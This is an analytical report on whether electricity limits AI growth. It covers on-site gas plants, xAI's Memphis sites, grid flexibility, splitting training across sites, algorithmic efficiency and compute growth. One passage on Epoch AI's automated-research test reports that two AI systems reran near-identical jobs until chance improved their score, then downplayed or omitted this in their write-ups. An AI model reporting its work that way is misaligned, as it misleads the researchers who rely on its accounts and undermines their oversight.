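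On-site power is growing faster than Cleanview forecast. In June, Thomas found about 90 GW of announced on-site capacity, of which 2 GW was operating and 1.1 GW was under construction. Three-quarters of the operating capacity belonged to xAI. By November, Newsroom America reported, Cleanview counted more than 115 GW announced, 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Cleanview had expected no more than 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year.

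The figure of 15.8 GW under construction is less reliable. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, wrote in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, but quadrupling June's 1.1 GW gives only 4.4 GW. Elsewhere, the June study counted 7.8 GW as under construction by including power plants not yet visible in satellite images if work had started on their data centers. The 15.8 GW may rest on a similarly loose definition.

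Larger totals are less reliable forecasts. According to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), BloombergNEF tracks 165 GW of U.S. gas plants proposed alongside data centers but does not predict that developers will build them. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, puts all U.S. gas capacity in development at 378 GW, up 50%. SemiAnalysis counts only binding equipment orders for on-site AI power and still gets 75 GW, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. A binding order is much better evidence than an announcement, though it doesn't show when the plant will run.

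If developers finish everything now under construction by the end of 2028, on-site plants will have a total capacity of about 9 GW on the narrow count or 21 GW on the broad one. Some projects that have not started could also open by then, since engines can arrive within a year or so of an order.

### Pipelines, permits and spare machines

Even with all its equipment, an on-site gas plant needs a fuel supply and an air permit. New Mexico blocked a proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle campus with a planned 2.45 GW on-site plant. Thomas expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. It promised Microsoft computing capacity there in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant.

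Thomas estimated that the national total could be as low as 5 GW at the end of 2027 if many projects met such delays, compared with 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant stayed on schedule. The total had nearly reached 5 GW by November 2026, so the lower estimate now looks too pessimistic.

Backup is a more lasting problem. When one power plant on a grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the difference, but a data center without a grid connection needs its own spare generators. A single 400 MW turbine would leave the site with no backup, which is another reason developers prefer many small machines. Nebius is installing 328 MW of fuel cells to guarantee about 250 MW. At that ratio, the 9 to 21 GW of on-site plants could reliably supply about 7 to 16 GW in 2028. That would cover between a third and four-fifths of the 19 GW shortfall in the Financial Times estimate, assuming the estimate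 left out on-site power.

Despite these limits, on-site power can replace a grid connection for years. A utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect a site in Virginia for many years. Vantage brought in eight gas turbines totaling 132 MW and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Neighbors a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines.

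### How xAI powered Colossus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has used temporary generators, permanent turbines, batteries and grid power at its two Memphis data centers. At the first, Colossus 1, mobile gas generators began to arrive in June 2024. They powered the first group of GPUs by early September, about four months after work on the site began.

In January 2025 the generators were still running while the city's utility arranged a new substation, which xAI paid for, to deliver the first 150 MW of grid power (Fortune (2025)). A request for another 150 MW was under review. By May 1 the grid power had arrived and xAI had 150 MW of batteries on site, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). xAI then began removing the temporary turbines.

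The generators therefore powered GPUs about eight months before the grid could. Some of the speed came from building the grid connection faster. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an essay that draws on permit records, xAI built its own substation in 97 days, a job that usually takes the utility 12 to 18 months.

For Colossus 2, which needed several times as much power, xAI started with portable turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Scientific American. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that regulators' emails show xAI had installed 59 turbines there without permits.

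xAI has since agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, as it opens a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant. Mississippi approved the permit for that plant's 41 turbines in March 2026, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*. xAI's speed thus depended partly on running turbines before it had permits for them, which other developers may be unwilling or unable to do.

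The grid connection came last. On November 29, 2026, Musk said that a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, was adding almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Two days after Musk's statement, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was in use.

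If Musk's figure is right, the permanent plant and the grid will together supply about 2.2 GW. Epoch AI expects the site to have 1.531 GW of IT capacity in early 2027, which would need roughly 1.8 to 2.1 GW with cooling and losses, so the site would need both sources at its peak. On-site power let xAI start years before most grid connections would have allowed, but the company still wanted grid power for its next gigawatt.

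Colossus also shows why counts of new plants can overstate growth. Much of the permanent plant's output will replace power from temporary turbines that are already in the national total.

### Batteries, solar and nuclear power

Batteries make on-site gas plants much more practical, although they have to be charged from another source. Thousands of chips in a training run can start or stop together, so the load can change faster than an engine or turbine can follow. Batteries respond in milliseconds. They can also power a site through a short outage or let it stop drawing from the grid for an hour or two.

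A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Tesla Megapack batteries at xAI's Memphis sites, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*. Meta's supplier plans to install 176 Megapacks with a total capacity of 678 MWh at an Ohio data center. If the Memphis units are the same size, they hold about 2,800 MWh, enough to supply 1.2 GW for a little over two hours.

Running a data center on solar power takes much more storage. If a solar farm averages a quarter of its maximum output, a steady 1 GW load needs about 4 GW of panels. To cover 14 hours without useful sunlight, the batteries would have to hold 14,000 MWh, or about 3,600 Megapacks of the Ohio type. Even then, the site would need gas generators or a grid connection for a run of cloudy days.

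Crosier and colleagues call renewable projects the fastest way to add new capacity, but say that permits, politics and local opposition can delay them for years. Thomas found that companies talk about clean energy but almost always build gas plants first. Project Jupiter, for example, has promised 500 MW of renewable capacity by 2028. If that were all solar, its output would average about 125 MW, or 5% of the planned 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

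Restarting a closed nuclear plant is faster than building one because the reactor, cooling system and transmission lines already exist. The owner still has to inspect and repair the plant and get approval from the nuclear regulator. Levitt and Giuffre expect restarts and upgrades to add about 3 GW by 2030, but only part of that can come online by 2028.

Contracts with nuclear plants that are already running add little new supply. Meta has signed a deal with the power company Vistra for 2.1 GW from existing plants, but that electricity was already serving other customers, except for any increase in the plants' output.

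New reactors will not help by 2028. Meta has signed a deal with Oklo for a 1.2 GW nuclear campus that might open around 2030. The developer Fermi America plans four large reactors in Texas but is years from getting permits, and its first 2 GW will come entirely from gas. Even Irish (2026), who heads a reactor developer, argues in *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* that no single power source is fast, dependable and large enough on its own.

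### Duke University's estimate of spare capacity

A data center that can briefly use less power may not need a new power plant, because the grid is short of capacity only in its busiest hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much new load the grid could take on if that load cut back in those hours.

They used nine years of hourly demand, from 2016 through 2024, for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each region. These cover about 95% of the country's peak load. For each region, they took the highest demand in any summer and any winter as the most that the grid could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to go:

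required cut = existing demand + new load − highest past demand for the season

When the result was negative, no cut was needed. They added up each year's cuts, divided the total by the energy the new load would use running at full power all year, and averaged this share over the nine years. They then searched for the amount of new load that made the average share 0.25%, 0.5% or 1%.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
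|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The often-quoted figure of about 100 GW comes from the middle row. A 1 GW data center that gave up 0.5% of its annual electricity would lose 43,800 MWh. Spread over 177 hours, that is an average cut of about 250 MW, or a quarter of its load. The lost computing would cost about $40 million a year, or half a percent of the site's roughly $8 billion annual cost. That is far less than the roughly $540 million of the chips' value that a month's delay wastes.

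But some hours would require much deeper cuts than the average. The new load would have to fall by more than a quarter in 71 of the 177 hours, and by more than half in 22 of them. Summaries often leave this out. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes recent studies as showing that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. A data center that could never cut more than 25% would fall short in the hours that need the deepest cuts, unless it had batteries or generators.

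The main objection is that the study compares total demand with total supply in each region without modeling transmission lines, so a site may not be able to get enough power delivered even if its region has gigawatts to spare. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their results as the amount of load that could connect without any grid expansion. Developers also want to build in particular places. The study finds 18 GW of room in PJM at the 0.5% level, but PJM expects 30 GW of data center growth between 2024 and 2030.

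The study also assumes that power plants can supply as much power in spring and autumn as at the summer peak, even though owners shut many of them for maintenance in those seasons. Other choices make the estimate too low. The study leaves out the reserve capacity that planners keep above past peaks, and it assumes that new data centers would otherwise run at full power every hour.

Using this capacity requires new connection rules more than new equipment. Gillett notes that current rules give no credit to customers willing to cover their own needs for short periods. Song and colleagues describe Connect and Manage, a program PJM had planned that would let large customers connect before grid upgrades were finished if they accepted power cuts. FERC rejected most of PJM's large-load plan in October. Without new rules, little of the 76 to 126 GW will be usable by 2028.

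### Trials of flexible load

Software can cut a data center's power use by pausing jobs, giving them fewer chips or limiting the power each chip draws. In May 2025, Colangelo and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs in a commercial data center in Phoenix. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, and others work for Nvidia, a local utility and EPRI.

The trial sorted jobs by how much delay each could tolerate. Some could not slow down at all, while others could lose up to half their speed over three to six hours. On two days when local electricity demand peaked, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. Every job stayed within its limit on those days and across the trial's 33 experiments.

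The trial was very small. Its 256 GPUs would draw about 100 kW at a typical rating of 400 watts each, so the cut was around 25 kW. The same percentage cut at a gigawatt campus would be 250 MW, which is 10,000 times as large. The team also measured power at the GPUs rather than for the whole building, and had profiled each job in advance.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Emerald AI, describes a later and harder trial in London, on a 130 kW cluster whose software had no advance information about which jobs were coming. Over five days, Britain's National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by 10 to 40% for two to ten hours at a time, and in one simulated emergency by about 30% within 40 seconds. The software slowed other jobs so that high-priority ones could run at nearly full speed.

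Both trials therefore depended on having low-priority work to delay. In Phoenix, training and similar jobs made up 50 to 90% of the work, but Berkeley Lab expects training to account for only about 20% of AI servers' power in 2030. A campus devoted to one huge training run has no lower-priority job to pause, so it would have to slow or stop the run itself. In Phoenix, limiting the chips' power slowed the training of new models more than it slowed inference or small adjustments to existing models.

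Google and Nvidia formed an alliance with Emerald AI in September to promote the idea, according to the Nvidia blog post *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026). A test at tens of megawatts on customers' real work would be much better evidence than either trial.

### Splitting a training run between sites

Splitting a training run across sites lets a company draw the same total electricity from several places instead of one. A company that cannot get 2 GW at one site may be able to get 500 MW at each of four. Google trained Gemini across several sites, which contradicts Thomas's claim that training requires all the computing to be in one location.

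The simplest way to train one model across several sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and different data. After each step, the sites exchange their calculated changes, average them, and apply the same update to every copy. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of changes is 16 trillion bits, which would take 1.6 seconds to send over a connection that carries 10 trillion bits a second. If each step takes 10 seconds of calculation, the exchange makes training up to 16% slower, although the sites can avoid some of the delay by sending early results while they calculate the rest.

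Distance adds a delay that a bigger connection cannot remove. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber. That hardly matters for one exchange per step, but chips that share the calculations within a single copy of the model may have to exchange results hundreds of times per step. At 5 milliseconds each, 500 exchanges would add 2.5 seconds to every step. Companies therefore keep the chips for each copy close together and spread only whole copies across sites.

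The sites can also exchange changes less often. Exchanging them once every hundred steps, for example, needs about a hundredth of the data capacity, but the copies of the model become more different between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. The sites also have to wait for the slowest one, so a power cut at one site can delay the whole run.

### Why inference is easier to place

Inference doesn't need this coordination because each request is separate, and any site with a copy of the model can handle it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes AI training as concentrated in a few dozen sites of up to 10 GW, while inference can use hundreds of sites of a few hundred megawatts each. Inference load also rises and falls smoothly with users' daily habits. A company can therefore put inference wherever a substation has spare capacity, even if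 the site is far too small for a leading training run.

But inference is harder to interrupt than training, because a training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, while chatbot users notice an outage at once. On-site power without a grid connection therefore suits training better, and inference sites have to respond to a grid shortage by sending requests elsewhere instead of delaying them.

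Williams and colleagues also tested this by moving 10% of the live requests at a Virginia cluster to one in Illinois during a winter peak on Dominion's system. This works only if the second site has idle servers and enough power to run them. The Illinois cluster was probably also on PJM's grid, since the Chicago utility ComEd helped with the test. If so, the move could relieve a congested power line in Virginia but not a shortage of power plants across PJM.

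## Whether better algorithms reduce the need for compute and electricity

Moving work between sites changes where a company uses electricity, but not how much. Better algorithms can cut the total because they get the same result from less computing. But a developer short of power can't count on research to make up the difference, because some of the most valuable methods save a great deal only in large training runs, and researchers need computing to run the experiments that find them. A shortage of power can therefore slow algorithmic progress too, so power and algorithms are not fully separate limits on AI.

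### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

The threefold-a-year estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach's team at MIT looked for the innovations that account for this reduction.

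The researchers first ran ablations, which measure a component's contribution by removing or replacing it. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the network's intermediate values before each processing step instead of after it. A newer way of encoding word positions saved a factor of 1.44.

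The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicts that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network behind most language models before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. One likely reason is that an old component works worse in a modern design than in its original one, so removing modern components one by one exaggerates the value of each.

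Some innovations were too hard to test in small models, so the team used estimates from other research. These put the gain at twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each piece of text, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to account for the original estimate.

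### Savings that grow with the training run

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

avoidable error = A × compute^(−α)

Avoidable error excludes the error that no model can eliminate because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cuts avoidable error by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

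In the experiments, the advantage of early Transformers over LSTMs grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as training runs got larger. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold for a 2017-size training run and 352-fold for a 2023-size run (1.3 × 10^22 calculations).

Another efficiency gain that grows with scale came from correcting earlier advice on how to use extra compute. An influential 2020 paper recommended spending most of it on making models larger. In 2022, a study known as Chinchilla found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. The 2020 advice wasted little compute in the smaller training runs of the time but more as runs grew, and by 2023 correcting it gave a 3.7-fold efficiency gain.

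All the other innovations multiply the gain by 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. That is still 6.5 times too small, but much closer than 76-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. The other design changes since 2017 made little difference. In the small models, a 2017-style Transformer needed only a third more compute than a modern one, and its error fell at nearly the same rate as compute increased.

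These results mean that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can reflect growth in model size rather than new inventions. If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer and developers had just trained larger ones every year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and researchers would have recorded that growth as algorithmic progress. Gundlach's team gives the example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

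### Criticisms of the result

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 22,000-fold estimate, replied in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He accepts that larger training runs probably explain a good part of the measured progress, and that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading for that reason. But he calls it "heroic" to extend the curves to training runs about 100,000 times the size of the experiments, because the effect of scale could itself change with scale. The team that ran the experiments had little compute, and its final ones took three days on eight older GPUs.

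The total is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. If that gap were 25% narrower or wider, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 calculations, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the current figure. However, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain in all these variants, so the conclusion that scale matters is more reliable than any of the totals.

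A University of Chicago team had reached a similar conclusion with a larger model of 165 million parameters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three methods that work at any size together gave a 3.5-fold gain, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer at large scale. The Transformer figure comes from a literature review, not the team's own tests.

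Ho also points out that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need ever-larger training runs do. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data, and its study covers only the period up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that scale may matter even more than the MIT team found. The team counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but two other studies put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs and found it still growing with compute. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, probably depends on scale too. It rewards a model for correct answers, so a model too weak to find any gets no rewards to learn from. Forethought concedes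 that nobody has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with scale.

These newer techniques matter more for the next few years than the comparison with LSTMs, because leading developers have already switched to Transformers. Their next gains may come from reinforcement learning, data and designs that nobody has published yet, and there is much less evidence on whether those gains will depend on larger training runs.

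DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of algorithms partly replacing compute. Its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson classifies DeepSeek's most valuable methods as working best at large scale. These methods greatly reduced DeepSeek's compute needs, but they would have saved far less for a company with only a few hundred chips.

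Models that run efficiently can also depend on large models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models to distillation from steadily improving large models. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once developers stopped training better large models.

### Finding new methods takes compute

A method that helps only in large training runs is hard to discover with small ones. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem: many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

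Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, doubts that this is a serious obstacle. Researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most independent researchers have. Both points seem right. Developers do not need a full-sized run to test every idea, but the experiments they do need have grown along with the models.

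Google DeepMind's experience suggests that compute still matters a great deal. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. This is one company's explanation of one score, and it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of organizational investment.

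Automated research needs compute of its own. OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of use now use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at public prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Whether AI can learn more from fewer experiments

A developer with a fixed amount of compute could still find methods faster by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the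 best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

An AI system's multiplier is the number of GPU-hours an expert needs to reach a score divided by the number the system needs to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match 40 GPU-hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. The leading systems' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

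The saving in electricity is smaller than the multiplier suggests, because the AI researcher also runs on chips. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Jaffe and Sherburn count GPU time at $2.50 an hour, so 40 hours of experiments cost $100, and at least $180 went to the AI models that planned, coded and checked them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it used the GPU about 1.4 times as efficiently, though that gain could be due to chance, and the total cost rose by 53%.

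The problems are also easier than most frontier research, because they have a clear score and quick feedback and need only one GPU. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The strongest experts repeated runs to learn how much the results varied by chance, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

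Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the test may not allow enough time to invent one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that did require invention. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal limit, to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In that method, which humans invented recently, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper that introduced it.

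Sol's method slowed training, and after an adjustment for this, its gain was 15% of the human method's. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both systems reran nearly identical training jobs until chance produced a better score, then downplayed or omitted this in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not match it.

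The systems in this test used part of their budget on reruns they had identified as useless, so a lack of compute probably wasn't the main problem, and more electricity would not have helped them much. AI systems can already get more out of a fixed amount of compute on well-defined problems, but neither test shows them inventing machine learning methods as good as the best human ones.

### Better algorithms and better chips

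Better algorithms reduce the calculations per result, while better chips increase the calculations per unit of electricity:

electricity = number of results × calculations per result ÷ calculations per unit of electricity

A developer can use a new algorithm on the chips it already owns, but a new chip saves nothing until the developer buys and installs it.

Better chips also help small and large training runs about equally, unlike many algorithms. For runs of about 10^16 calculations, Gundlach's team estimates that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the period they studied. They compare this with a 32-fold improvement in ten years from Moore's law, the historical tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. Chips may therefore have improved faster than algorithms for small runs.

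Analysts can easily count the same saving twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a new chip that can work with less precise numbers. Once engineers adapt the training software to use this feature, the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. An analyst might count that saving once as algorithmic progress and again as more calculations per dollar from the chip.

A chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can move data, not only on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which takes account of both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, a hardware gain that a count of calculations doesn't include.

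### Why cheaper AI may use more electricity

When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Efficiency reduces total electricity use if the elasticity is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1.

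Suppose an AI service uses 10 TWh a year, and a better algorithm cuts the computing per request to a third. If the price also falls to a third, the number of requests grows by a factor of 3^elasticity.

| Elasticity | Number of requests | Electricity per request | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as many | one third | 5.8 TWh |
| 1 | 3 times as many | one third | 10 TWh |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as many | one third | 17.3 TWh |

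A more efficient chip can cause a much smaller rebound than an algorithm that cuts the cost of both chips and electricity, because the chip may lower the price of AI by much less. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data center. If a new chip used a third of the electricity for each calculation but cost just as much to buy, the price of the service would fall by less than 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, requests would grow by only about 7%, and total electricity use would fall to 3.6 TWh. In practice, new chips usually make calculations cheaper as well, so the rebound would be larger.

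Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for AI. A lower price by itself raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1, so growth in spending is a clue. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarized in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Yet Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1, because the models also became much more capable, so customers might have used more AI even at the old prices.

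Training has its own rebound effect, because a developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model usually spends the savings on training a better one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models," as Josephson quotes him. Amodei adds that only a company's financial resources limit this.

According to Berkeley Lab's history of U.S. data centers, efficiency gains held electricity use flat from 2014 to 2016, but growth in computing has since outpaced them. Some of the growth in demand for computing would have happened even if its cost had not fallen, so only part of the later increase in electricity use is a rebound effect.

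If a data center is already drawing all the power it can get, a rebound can't increase its electricity use. Better algorithms let the owner do more computing with the same megawatts. Efficiency is worth more to the owner when power is limited this way, but it frees no power for anyone else.

### Progress with a fixed supply of power

Gundlach's team warns that energy limits could substantially slow algorithmic progress if most efficiency gains need larger training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT study, Forethought estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if every run had stayed at 10^18 calculations. Most of the progress at the slower rate came from the one-time switch to the Transformer. A run of 10^18 calculations is tiny by current standards, so the slowdown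 could be different if runs were fixed at today's size.

If power were fixed and methods kept improving as fast as before, AI would advance at nearly two-thirds of its current pace of 0.55 units a year on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. It would advance more slowly if better methods depend on compute. Training compute would grow only through more efficient chips, by 1.33-fold a year instead of about 4.2-fold, which is a fifth of the usual growth on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes that the compute-dependent part of methods' contribution also shrinks to a fifth.

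| Share of progress in methods that depends on compute growth | From methods, per year | From more efficient chips, per year | Total, as share of current pace | Time to make one year's current progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.05 | 64% | 1.6 years |
| Half | 0.18 | 0.05 | 42% | 2.4 years |
| All | 0.06 | 0.05 | 20% | about 5 years |

The first row would be right if progress came mainly from better data and more or better researchers. The last row is close to the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which methods improve only as fast as the compute for experiments grows. The middle row seems the most reasonable, and Forethought's estimate roughly supports it, but the evidence for it comes mostly from small models and a period before reasoning models.

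Power is also unlikely to stop growing completely. If the power for training still grew by 29% a year, the rate Berkeley Lab gives for all data centers in 2026, AI progress would continue at a little over half its current pace under the middle assumption. Companies could also move power from inference to training. Training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024, so moving all the power to training would have nearly tripled training's share. That increase could happen only once, and it would have left no power for serving customers.

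AI researchers could change these results the most. Each GPU-hour of experiments would have to become about 3.2 times as productive every year to make up for the lost growth in experimental compute. The multiplier in TasteVal has recently grown by a factor of 16 a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a published forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that a trend from one-GPU problems also holds for the largest experiments. If it holds, a power shortage would slow algorithmic progress far less than estimated in the table.

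All these estimates are for a limit that affects every leading developer. If only one company runs short of power, it can keep improving its methods by copying what better-supplied rivals discover, though it will gain less from methods that need large runs.

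## What has limited AI computing since 2024

Companies have bought AI chips, built data centers and borrowed money at record rates since 2024, so it is now possible to tell which input ran short, when and for whom. If power was short, delivered chips sat in storage because no site could run them. If chips were short, finished buildings had power but few servers. If money was short, chips and powered sites were available, but no buyer could pay for them.

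These signs are easy to miss because companies plan around shortages. A developer that expects a late grid connection orders its chips for a later date, and one that expects late chips slows construction. Equipment therefore sits idle mostly because of shortages that nobody foresaw, while expected shortages show up in what buyers will pay or promise for earlier delivery.

A shortage of compute could result from a shortage of any of the three inputs. Amazon's forecast that demand will exceed its cloud capacity through 2027 is consistent with a wait for substations, memory chips or electricians.

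### How fast compute has grown

By January 2026, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined compute of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

The timing of that slowdown does not fit a power shortage well. Growth dropped after 2023 and has been roughly steady since, while power became scarcer. PJM's capacity price, for example, rose more than tenfold between the years beginning in June 2024 and June 2027. Epoch AI associates the fast growth of 2023 with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips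 by the quarter that ended in July 2026, so any further slowdown could be a lull between chip generations.

Sales are a poor test for a power shortage, though, because a chip in a warehouse counts as sold. A constant delay would not even change the growth rate. If total compute sold doubles every nine months and every chip waits the same time before it runs, then:

compute running = compute sold to date × 2^(−wait in months ÷ 9)

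With a three-month wait, the compute in operation would be 21% below the total sold, and with a six-month wait it would be 37% below. In both cases it would still double every nine months, and its growth would slow only if the wait got longer.

Epoch AI's figures for individual sites avoid this problem because they count only the power a facility can already draw. By its figures, Colossus 1 had the most computing power of any site in September 2024, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. New Carlisle had the equivalent of 300,000 by June 2025, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 was also the largest operating site by power in September 2026, with 946 MW of IT capacity, but that New Carlisle had passed it by November.

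Compute at the largest single site has grown faster than the total compute of all chips sold. OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But companies this rich would probably be the last to run out of power, so their growth is weak evidence about whether power limits other companies.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A severe power shortage there should also have pushed chips abroad, although the 72% share covers several years and could hide a recent decline. Buyers are still taking deliveries. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter, with the compute of 2 million H100s. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, those TPUs would need about 1.7 GW of IT capacity, more than any single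 site has today.

### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip contains logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic and packages the leading AI chips.

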